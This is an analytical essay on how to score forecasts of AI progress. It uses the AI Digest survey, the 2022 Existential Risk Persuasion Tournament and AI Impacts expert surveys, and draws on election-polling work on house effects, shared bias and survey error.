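The AI Digest survey has enough numbers to try most of these measures. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and its 421 respondents came mostly through X and a newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and Epoch AI thinks the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else. The group forecast is the median of the respondents' median forecasts.

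In the table, the error is in log-odds for the first four questions and a log ratio for the other three. "Start" is the figure respondents saw when the survey opened, and the last column shows how many of their 80% ranges contained the outcome.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 | 87.0% |
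| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 86.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | +0.64 | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −1.16 | 73.0% |

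The four log-odds errors average +0.27, so on average people expected slightly too little progress. Their standard deviation is 0.68, and dividing by the square root of 4 gives a standard error of 0.34. With only four errors, a 95% interval extends about 3.2 standard errors each way, from −0.81 to +1.35. Correcting a 60% forecast by the average error gives 66%, but using the ends of the interval gives 40% and 85%. The benchmark results therefore don't establish whether people tend to expect too much progress or too little.

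Even this understates the uncertainty, because the four benchmarks partly measure the same improvement in models. With the same average and spread, it would take about 25 independent benchmarks for the average to reach two standard errors.

The average is also sensitive to individual scores. It falls to +0.02 without Cybench, and it is +0.19 with the OSWorld score that Epoch AI first published, 66.3%. Counting outcomes is similarly inconclusive. Four of the five benchmark outcomes, including RE-Bench, were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly, and a fair coin would give at least four heads in five tosses 19% of the time.

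The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because the overall median fell between two groups that missed in opposite directions. The jump from 2% to 24% came in December 2024, while the survey was still open, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points below the final score before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterwards. Those medians, roughly 10% and 50%, have log-odds errors of about +1.8 and −0.4. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 people on the final leaderboard answered before o3 and 275 after.

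A forecaster can rank well and still be systematically biased. Ajeya Cotra came third on the leaderboard but overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, as her review on Planned Obsolescence shows. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups' accuracy scores did not differ significantly.

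The pace ratio can change substantially with the starting value. On SWE-Bench Verified, it is 0.78 when measured from the 55% that respondents first saw, but 0.56 when measured from o3's reported 71.7%. AI Digest did not count the o3 score because it was the best of five attempts.

Respondents put the chance of a rise in OpenAI's risk levels at 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and 65% for model autonomy. The organisers resolved all three questions as yes. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, and their average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without the disputed CBRN question, the average is 0.14. All three signed errors are positive, but if the forecasts were right and the questions independent, there would still be a 12% chance of three yeses.

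Revenue was the largest underestimate outside Cybench. The outcome was 1.9 times the median forecast, and only 58% of the 80% ranges contained it. The out-of-date starting figure explains part of this. Epoch AI calculates that respondents who expected revenue to triple would have said $19.2 billion if they had known the true starting level, but the outcome was still 1.6 times that amount. The error is large even after this correction, but it comes from a single outcome for three companies in one year, which is too little data to calculate a standard error.

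Across all seven questions, about 77% of 906 ranges contained the outcome, close to the target of 80%. These ranges provide only seven tests, because everyone who answered a given question, such as the 111 people who gave a range for revenue, was forecasting the same event. The OSWorld figure may also have been calculated before the score was corrected, since Epoch AI's appendix still gives the old score in its discussion of that benchmark.

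### Comparing forecasts with a baseline

A score means little alone, because some questions are much harder than others. Scoring rules are tools for comparing forecasts, according to *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), and a simple rule makes a useful rival. The comparison is usually a skill score:

Skill = 1 − (forecasters' average error / baseline's average error)

A skill score of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means the forecasters did no better than the simple rule, and a negative score means they did worse.

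The simplest baseline is "no change". On the four percentage benchmarks, repeating the starting scores would have missed by 39.9 points on average, while the median forecasts missed by 10.1, a skill of 0.75. This baseline is easy to beat, since the best score on a benchmark can only rise. On public concern, though, the no-change error was under 0.2 points and the forecasters' error was about 1.4, because they expected a surge in concern that didn't happen.

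A baseline that assumes the trend continues is harder to beat. The best OSWorld score rose from 12.2% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of that year. Extending this trend for another year gives about 43% if it is linear in percentage points, or 54% if it is linear in log-odds. The median forecast of 60% was closer than either to the outcome of 72.6%.

Extrapolating the revenue figures that the survey showed forecasters would have been more accurate than their median forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Growth at the same rate would bring it to $18.2 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's grew from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and the same growth rate gives $6.3 billion a year later. Leaving xAI at $0.1 billion, the total is $24.6 billion.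 Actual combined revenue was 1.2 times this total and 1.9 times the median forecast.

However, someone who knows the outcome can easily pick a baseline that makes forecasters look bad. OpenAI's revenue grew much more slowly between June and August 2024, from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion. Extending the trend from only those two months would have put revenue at $5.7 billion by the end of 2025 and made the median forecast look excellent. The scorer should therefore write down the baseline, including the period used to measure the trend, at the same time as the resolution rule.

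## Comparing groups of forecasters on the same questions

Scorers can also compare forecasters with one another. When several groups answer the same questions at about the same time, a simple model splits each group's signed error into four parts:

Error of group i on question j = b + hᵢ + sⱼ + nᵢⱼ

- b is the shared bias, the lean that all the groups have on questions of this kind.
- hᵢ is the house effect of group i, its steady lean relative to the other groups. The house effects add up to zero because each one is a distance from the groups' average.
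- sⱼ is the question shock, a surprise that shifts every group's error on question j by the same amount. A breakthrough that nobody foresaw causes a positive shock, and a stalled project causes a negative one. Over many questions the shocks average out to zero.
- nᵢⱼ is noise, meaning whatever else affected group i on question j.

In this invented example, three groups forecast the scores on four benchmarks. The figures are signed errors in percentage points, with no noise.

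| Question | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +19 | +15 | +11 | +15 |
| 2 | +7 | +3 | −1 | +3 |
| 3 | +13 | +9 | +5 | +9 |
| 4 | +5 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Average | +11 | +7 | +3 | +7 |

Group A's error is 8 points above group C's on every question, so the house effects are clearly +4 for A, 0 for B and −4 for C. The shared bias is much harder to estimate. These numbers come from a shared bias of +5 and question shocks that happened to average +2, but a shared bias of zero and shocks averaging +7 would give an identical table. Based on the four question averages, the average error of +7 has a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval from about −3 to +17. If a hundred more groups answered the same four questions, the interval would stay about as wide, because there would still be only four shocks.

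A scorer can calculate house effects as soon as the forecasts close, before any outcomes are known. Group A's error is the outcome minus A's forecast, and the average error is the outcome minus the average forecast. Subtracting the average error from A's error cancels the outcome and leaves the average forecast minus A's forecast. For the same reason, comparing forecasts can't reveal a bias that all the groups share. If every score in the example had been 20 points lower, the house effects would be the same, but the average error would be −13 instead of +7.

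### What election polls show about shared errors

Jackman used a version of this model for the Australian polls of 2004. Each poll result was the sum of true support that day, the polling firm's bias and sampling error, and true support could drift a little from day to day. Jackman fixed the last day's support at the official result, which was 52.74% for the Coalition, the governing conservative alliance, once minor-party votes had gone to the voters' next choices. Without this constraint the model "unravels", because raising support by 3 points every day and lowering every firm's bias by 3 points would fit the polls equally well.

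Differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variation in the published figures. The next table gives Jackman's estimate of each firm's average error (poll minus result), so a negative number means the firm underestimated the Coalition. The last column subtracts the average of the five errors, −2.9, from each firm's error.

| Polling organisation | Error against the result | Lean relative to the five |
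|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | +0.1 | +3.0 |
| ACNielsen | −1.1 | +1.8 |
| Newspoll | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| Roy Morgan | −4.9 | −2.0 |
| ANU/ninemsn | −5.7 | −2.8 |

Galaxy was almost exactly right and Newspoll was nearly 3 points too low, but comparing the firms only with one another would have made Newspoll look neutral and Galaxy the most extreme. The house effects also depend on which firms are compared. Without Roy Morgan and ANU/ninemsn, Galaxy's relative lean falls from 3.0 points to 1.4.

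In the 2004 US election, by contrast, the polling firms' errors did cancel out. Pickup and Johnston (2008), in *Campaign trial heats as election forecasts*, found large and significant biases in a third of the firms, but the industry as a whole converged on the truth. Both countries had clear house effects, but only Australia had a large shared error, so disagreement between firms did not show whether they shared a bias.

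Before the 2012 American election, Votamatic's *Looking for House Effects* compared firms' state polls with a model built from those polls. Relative to that model, Public Policy Polling (PPP) leaned 0.7 points toward Barack Obama, and Rasmussen leaned 0.9 points toward Mitt Romney. The analysis included the caveat that even Rasmussen might be leaning toward Obama and "we just aren't able to tell". After the vote, Fordham University graded the firms' national polls. PPP, which critics had often derided as Democratic-leaning, was the most accurate, and Rasmussen came 24th out of 28, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *A post-election polling review*. State and national polls can have different errors, but PPP may have looked too favourable to Obama beside its rivals because it was closer to the truth.

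Comparing groups of forecasters doesn't reveal a bias they all share. According to W. Joseph Campbell's summary, *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2022), from the survey researchers' association AAPOR, found that polls for the 2020 elections underestimated support for Donald Trump regardless of the method used or how close to the election they were taken. AI forecasts could have the same problem if researchers, superforecasters and amateurs all rely on the same published trends.

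Shirani-Mehr and colleagues measured the typical size of such shared errors in election polls. Each election in their data is like one forecasting question, and the error common to all its polls is like a question shock. The average absolute shared error was 2.1 percentage points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. To test whether extra scatter in individual polls could explain the misses, they simulated unbiased polls with twice the usual sampling variance. The real polling averages were still further from the results than the simulated ones, especially in the Senate and governors' races. The usual 95% margin of error contained the result for only 73% of Senate polls, 74% of governors' polls and 88% of presidential polls.

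Averaging more polls doesn't reduce an error that they share. Suppose the shared error is typically 2 points and each poll adds a separate error of 3 points. One poll will typically miss by 3.6 points, the average of ten polls by 2.2, and the average of a hundred by 2.0. Pooling can even make the margin of error more misleading, because it narrows the margin without reducing the shared error. Jackman gives the example of one poll at 53%, with a margin of 2.6 points, and a larger one at 50%, with a margin of 2.0. The pooled estimate is 51.1%, with a margin of 1.5. If both polls were 3 points too low, the right answer would be about 54%, which is inside the first poll's margin and outside the pooled one.

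Pollsters can distinguish a lasting bias from a shock in one election because they have data from many elections. AAPOR reports that since the 1930s, polls have underestimated each major US party about equally often, and have seldom missed in the same direction for more than a couple of presidential elections in a row. A scorer with data from only 2016 and 2020 would have seen a large, consistent bias toward the Democrats and couldn't have known whether it would last.

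House effects are easier to measure than shared bias, but estimates of them still contain error. Individual polls have quirks, so averaging a firm's errors can give a falsely precise figure, according to the blog post *Estimated house effects biases of pre election surveys from different pollsters* (2020). The post adds that the estimates apply to only one campaign, and that a small estimated bias doesn't prove a firm is better. Timing can also distort the comparison. In *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, Tierney and Volfovsky (2022) note that the usual estimates of polling error are extremely sensitive to the gap between the poll and the election. AI forecasts can have the same problem. For example, the AI Digest survey's median forecast for FrontierMath rose sharply after OpenAI announced o3.

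### How much a few related questions are worth

Question shocks average out fastest when they are independent, and questions about AI benchmarks aren't. One better model can raise the scores on all of them. Suppose the errors on any two questions have a correlation ρ. The number of independent questions that would give an equally precise average is

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the actual number of questions. With four questions, the variance of the average error is a sixteenth of the sum of four variances and twelve covariances. If each error has variance σ² and the correlation is 0.5, that is (4σ² + 12 × 0.5σ²) / 16 = 0.625σ². One independent question would give σ², so the four questions are worth 1/0.625 = 1.6 independent ones.

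| Actual questions | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, no number of questions can provide more information than two independent ones. The same principle applies to any overlapping sources. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly and that the sources' combined value is limited.

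Correlated errors tend to be close together, so the usual standard error understates the uncertainty. With four questions and a correlation of 0.5, the textbook formula typically gives a standard error less than half the true one. The 95% interval in the three-group example, already 20 points wide, would then be far too narrow.

Four questions are too few to estimate the correlation, so a scorer has to assume one and check whether the conclusion holds for other values. As a rough guide from polling, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 between polling errors in different races in the same state and year. Benchmarks that the same few AI systems attempt could easily be as closely related, but 0.5 is only a plausible guess for AI forecasts.

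Adding forecasters can't make up for a shortage of independent questions, because it reduces only the noise. It may not reduce the noise much if the forecasters discuss the questions with each other.

Related questions are much less of a problem for measuring the gap between two groups than for measuring the bias of forecasters in general, because a shock that raises both groups' errors by the same amount cancels out when a scorer subtracts one group's error from the other's. A short list of benchmarks can therefore show fairly well which group expected less progress, even though it is a poor guide to whether forecasters in general expect too little.

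### The 2022 tournament's four AI questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the same questions to 80 superforecasters and 89 experts at the same time (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute published the probability that each group gave to each of the four AI outcomes. All four happened, so each log score is the logarithm of the corresponding probability.

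| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Superforecasters' log score | Experts' log score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | −2.38 | −1.54 | 0.83 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | −2.63 | −1.39 | 1.24 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | −1.60 | −0.83 | 0.77 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | −3.77 | −2.45 | 1.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | −2.60 | −1.55 | 1.04 |

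The average gap is 1.04, so the experts typically gave about 2.8 times (e^1.04) as much probability to what happened. The gap is large on every question, as it would be with a real house effect. The log score shows the direction of the difference here only because all four outcomes were faster than expected. If progress had been slow, the superforecasters would have scored better with the same forecasts.

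The experts' figures may come from very few people. Only five AI specialists answered one of the tournament's longer-range AI questions, and nine answered another. If a similarly small group answered all four questions in the table, their personal views would push every gap in the same direction. The gaps would then describe those few people and might not hold for AI experts in general, however the organisers recruited them.

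How strongly the results favour the experts depends on how related the questions are. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply their probability ratios, and the outcomes would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Treating them as 1.6 independent questions cuts the factor to about 5. This adjustment is crude, but a factor of 5 is still meaningful evidence that the experts' AI forecasts were better.

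Both groups could still have been biased. Suppose each percentage was the chance of at least as much progress as occurred. If the experts' probabilities were right and the questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes was 0.2%. If the questions were as closely linked as possible, it was 8.6%, the smallest of the four probabilities. For the superforecasters, the corresponding figures are 0.003% and 2.3%. The four results therefore cast serious doubt on the superforecasters' AI forecasts under either assumption, but they are only weak evidence against the experts' forecasts if the questions were closely linked.

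### The other questions in the tournament

Both groups erred in the opposite direction on climate technology. The signed errors below are log ratios, and a negative number means a group overestimated progress.

| Question (2024) | Outcome | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Superforecasters' error | Experts' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 | −0.51 | −0.76 |
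| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, million tonnes | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 | −3.47 | −4.09 |

Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on both climate questions, as they had on AI, so their house effect ran in the same direction in both fields. The error they shared with the experts, however, changed direction. Moving all superforecaster predictions toward the experts' because of the AI results would therefore have made these two worse. The carbon capture figures also show why the house effect is easier to measure than the bias. The outcome is so small that rounding it to 0.01 could noticeably change both groups' errors, but the gap of 0.63 between those errors depends only on the two forecasts.

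Over all 38 questions with known outcomes, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the large gap on the four AI questions. If superforecasters and experts had tied on the other 34, their average log-score gap of 1.04 on AI would have shrunk to 0.11 over all 38. If superforecasters had instead given the actual outcome 90% on each of those 34 questions and experts had given it 80%, the overall gap would have nearly closed. The Institute used a different accuracy measure, so these log-score figures are only an illustration.

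The typical individual forecaster did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change earns good scores on such questions, but it hurt accuracy on AI benchmarks between 2022 and 2025. The two groups' near-equal accuracy over the whole tournament is therefore a poor reason to trust them equally on AI.

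The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, because the median removes much of the individual noise. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Despite the benefits of skill and pooling, the forecasts on AI were still too low.

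Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that domain experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about threats to humanity, especially long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. Hadshar reports that the spread of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of the first "advanced AI" narrowed by 38%, while the spread of the experts' estimates widened by 35%. The tournament defined "advanced AI" by a list of tests, and the median date was 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. Forecasters may converge because they share good information or because they copy one another, and in the second case 80 forecasters provide far fewer than 80 independent opinions.

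In the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't consistently favour either high or low estimates of risk. There may be no relationship, but 38 questions measure each person's skill imprecisely, which would weaken any real correlation, so it's unclear whether accuracy on resolved questions can help show whose long-run forecasts to trust.

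The two groups already lean differently on questions that won't resolve until 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the AI specialists, only five of whom answered, gave it 9%. If Bostrom affirms it, the specialists' log score will be better by 2.20. Otherwise, the superforecasters' score will be better by only 0.08, which would barely change the comparison.

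## Tracing error in expert surveys to who was asked and how

A survey of experts can produce a wrong forecast for two reasons. The experts may be wrong about AI, or the published number may not match what the experts believe. Total survey error covers only the mismatch, so a scorer has to split the error before using the framework on forecasts:

Survey's number − outcome = (survey's number − population's belief) + (population's belief − outcome)

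The population's belief is the number the organisers would have published if every expert they meant to study had answered and they had recorded every answer correctly. The first bracket is survey error, and the second can be called belief error. Suppose a survey gives 2047 for a milestone, the whole population would have said 2042, and the milestone arrives in 2035. The total error is +12 years, made up of +5 years of survey error and +7 of belief error. (For benchmark scores, every subtraction runs the other way.)

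AI researchers could all sincerely expect a milestone in 2042 and be wrong, because they don't decide when it happens. Election pollsters can mostly ignore this kind of belief error because voters decide the result themselves.

The two parts of the error can also offset each other. If the survey in the same example had given 2036, its total error would have been only +1 year, the sum of −6 years of survey error and +7 years of belief error. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that the respondents were typical experts.

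Survey error comes from who was on the list, whom the organisers picked from it, who replied, how the organisers defined and worded the question, and how they turned the raw answers into a published date. Each of these sources needs its own estimate.

### Who is on the list

The best-documented case is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), along with its 2016 and 2022 forerunners. All three surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined 2023 answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

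Coverage error arises when the list of people to contact differs from the population of interest. The 2016 and 2022 lists contained authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023 the organisers added three more conferences and a journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked.

One way to estimate coverage error is to compare the people on a narrow list with those a wider list adds. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by comparing the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who hadn't. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were three months apart. Their dates for the full automation of labour (FAOL) were 6.3 years apart, but the forecast date was 93 years away. FAOL is the point at which people could build machines to do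 every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

This comparison leaves out experts who don't publish at any of the six venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) compares the 2016 survey with one by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who put an almost identical question to a broader group. Walsh's median dates were 2065 for robotics experts and 2061 for AI experts, against 2057 for the machine-learning authors in the 2016 survey. A gap of four to eight years is small for a forecast four decades out. Engineers at AI companies who never publish could still hold quite different views, and surveys that recruit from lists of authors will not reach them.

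Sampling error comes from chance differences in who ends up in the sample. In 2022 the organisers invited a random half of the authors. In 2023 they invited everyone they could reach, but to keep the survey short they gave each person a random subset of the questions, so chance still affected who answered each one. The usual way to estimate sampling error is the bootstrap, which draws respondents at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the date. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the date varies.

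Grace and colleagues tested how much the forecast HLMI date changed between 2022 and 2023, using only people whom they had asked for a year. The 95% interval for the change extends 4.9 years each way, mostly because the 2022 sample was small. If individual answers were equally scattered in both surveys, the 2023 sample alone would have a margin of about two years.

### Who answers

Most people on the list don't reply. The table includes a fourth survey, from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which in 2019 polled authors from the same two conferences.

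| Survey | People contacted | Responses | Response rate | Answers on HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 259 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | 289 |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 461 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,714 |

In the AI Impacts surveys, the last column is smaller mainly because only a random subset of respondents saw the HLMI question. The drop in the 2019 survey is more concerning. Of its 524 respondents, 214 didn't answer the forecasting questions, partly because a technical error had removed questions from some copies. The response rate was 20%, but only 11% of the people contacted gave a usable HLMI forecast.

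A low response rate does no harm if the people who reply think like those who don't. For an average, the error is

Non-response error = (1 − r) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

where r is the response rate. At 15%, if non-respondents would have named dates five years later on average, the survey's date is 0.85 × 5 = 4.3 years too early. The response rate is public, but the non-respondents' average is exactly what nobody knows, so researchers have to estimate it indirectly.

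One approach is to compare respondents with non-respondents using public data. Grace and colleagues did this for 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to the 2023 survey. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

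A trait can skew the survey's result only if it goes with different forecasts, and of these traits only region did. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they made up about 39% of those who gave both a forecast and a region. If we treat people now in Asia and people who studied there as one group, their true share would be 39/0.84 = 46%. Correcting the shortfall of about 7 percentage points would make the forecast date 0.07 × 11, or about 0.8 years, earlier.

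This is a simple version of weighting, in which pollsters count people from under-represented groups more heavily. Sarig and colleagues point out that weighting works only under assumptions about how the recorded traits relate to who replies and what they say. If researchers who think AI is overhyped delete the invitation but otherwise resemble their colleagues, weighting by region or citations will not correct for their missing answers.

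The organisers tried to prevent this kind of self-selection by offering $50, after a paid pilot group replied at a much higher rate than an unpaid one, and by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". But the emails also linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could find out more. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample, though they may still have been somewhat overrepresented.

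In one case, the earlier forecasts of people who didn't reply are known. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey, and could match 49 of the replies to a usable earlier forecast. In 2016, those 49 had together given HLMI a 50% chance by 2062, four years later than the full sample's 2058. With only 49 people, the gap could easily be chance, though it fits the finding that people educated in Asia, who tend to give earlier dates, were less likely to answer again.

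Selection can also happen when organisers choose the experts. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 42% of the domain experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about AI. Whether 42% is too high depends on whom the experts should represent. It might be about right for people who study threats to humanity's survival, but it would be far too high for AI researchers in general.

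People in that movement probably expect faster AI progress than most researchers do. If so, the tournament's expert forecasts on AI may have been less typical of researchers' views but more accurate, which would fit with their better results on the AI questions. Showing that a panel is unrepresentative therefore doesn't show that its forecasts are bad.

### What the question is about

A survey organiser may want to know when AI will transform the economy but ask when machines will beat people at every task. This mismatch is an error in defining the target.

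The AI Impacts surveys asked when narrower tasks would be feasible, meaning that a top laboratory could do them within a year if it chose to. The 2019 survey asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public". A task can be feasible for years before anybody does it. AI had missed the forecast date for the video game Angry Birds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest one possible explanation is that no large laboratory had tried. Scoring feasibility forecasts against public achievements will make the forecasters look more optimistic than they were.

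The 2019 survey also used a looser definition of human-level AI. Machines had to be better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, but they did not have to be cheaper. This should have led to an earlier date, but the 2019 respondents gave 2060, two years later than the 2016 respondents had given for the stricter definition. Perhaps researchers had become slightly more pessimistic, or perhaps many of them answer a general question about human-level AI regardless of the exact definition. The 49 people from 2016 saw the strict definition again in 2019 and gave 2076, but they were a small group who had tended to give late dates before.

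Giving each definition to a random half of the same sample would settle this. The AI Impacts surveys varied other features of the question this way, and the answers differed greatly.

### How the wording changes the answer

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by rewording a question without changing its logical content. AI Impacts asked a random half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with settled beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

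Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw medians from 2023, before any curve fitting.

| Question | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
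| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability of HLMI by given dates gave a median of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point at 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second.

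The same pattern holds for narrower questions. For the automation of retail sales jobs, the median person who gave probabilities put a 50% chance on it happening by 2043. That was later than about 85% of the answers from people who gave years.

The effect also appeared in 2016, 2019 and 2022, always in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues report that naming years shortened the 2019 timelines by 57%, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, so the reduction is about 43%. They caution that the 2019 effect would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made, but it is unlikely to be a fluke because the later and much larger survey also found it.

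Nobody has established why the two versions of the question get different answers. One possibility is that the options act as hints. A person who sees boxes for 10, 20 and 40 years may spread some probability over each, and might have answered differently with boxes for 5, 10 and 15. The organisers used 40 years by accident where other questions used 50, and kept it so that the surveys would stay comparable. It is also unclear which version gives better forecasts, so the AI Impacts researchers combine the answers. They ask about every task both ways, so scorers can compare the two versions once enough tasks have known outcomes.

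The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a difference of 69 years. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. The organisers randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the gap must come mainly from the questions.

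Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question came after several others about specific jobs, including one that asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well name a later date. A follow-up survey could test this by asking the FAOL question without the job questions before it.

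In a third approach, the organisers asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own areas had covered since they started working in them, then extended the rate of progress each answer implied. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. It is only loosely comparable to either, because some areas of AI could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

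In the same 2023 survey, the median researcher gave human-level machines a 50% chance within 20 years or a 10% chance within 50 years, depending on how the question was worded. Other wording changes, such as adding an extra example to a question about AI safety research, made no detectable difference.

This is awkward for the error formula, which assumes that the population has a belief to measure. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on these dates undefined or unstable. A practical solution is to treat the population's belief as a range, from the earliest date that any wording produces to the latest, and to say so when reporting survey error.

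### From thousands of answers to one date

Before analysing the responses, the 2023 organisers dropped about 8% of the answers about dates, mostly because they were incomplete or gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. They changed answers such as "2033" to 10 years and recorded "never" as 100 million years.

Each remaining answer consists of three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's points, then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The forecast date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

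Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. The original researchers used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which can pass through two points exactly but usually not three. Their fitting method also treats a gap of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%, although moving from 99% to 94% is a much bigger change in belief than moving from 50% to 45%. As a result, the curve sometimes passes far from one of the points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

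Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Replacing them with flexible curves that pass through all three points hardly changed the combined forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable and the worst errors were at the ends of people's ranges, where they have little effect on the 50% date.

The method of combining people's answers matters more. Suppose five respondents put the chance of FAOL by 2060 at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%. The mean is about 20% and the median is 2%. In the survey data, a few high answers raise the mean for early years, and a few low answers lower it for distant ones. The median therefore starts below the mean and later overtakes it, which makes the group look more certain than the mean does. On FAOL by 2080 or 2100, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so neither the mean nor the median describes a typical respondent.

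Averaging the years would not give a useful estimate. Among people who gave years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL is 784,000 years, and a few answers of "never" are enough to produce that. Some statisticians favour the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts, but it fails when people answer 0% or 100%, as many did.

Adamczewski's preferred version combines the flexible curves with the median, and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. The table compares it with the original method.

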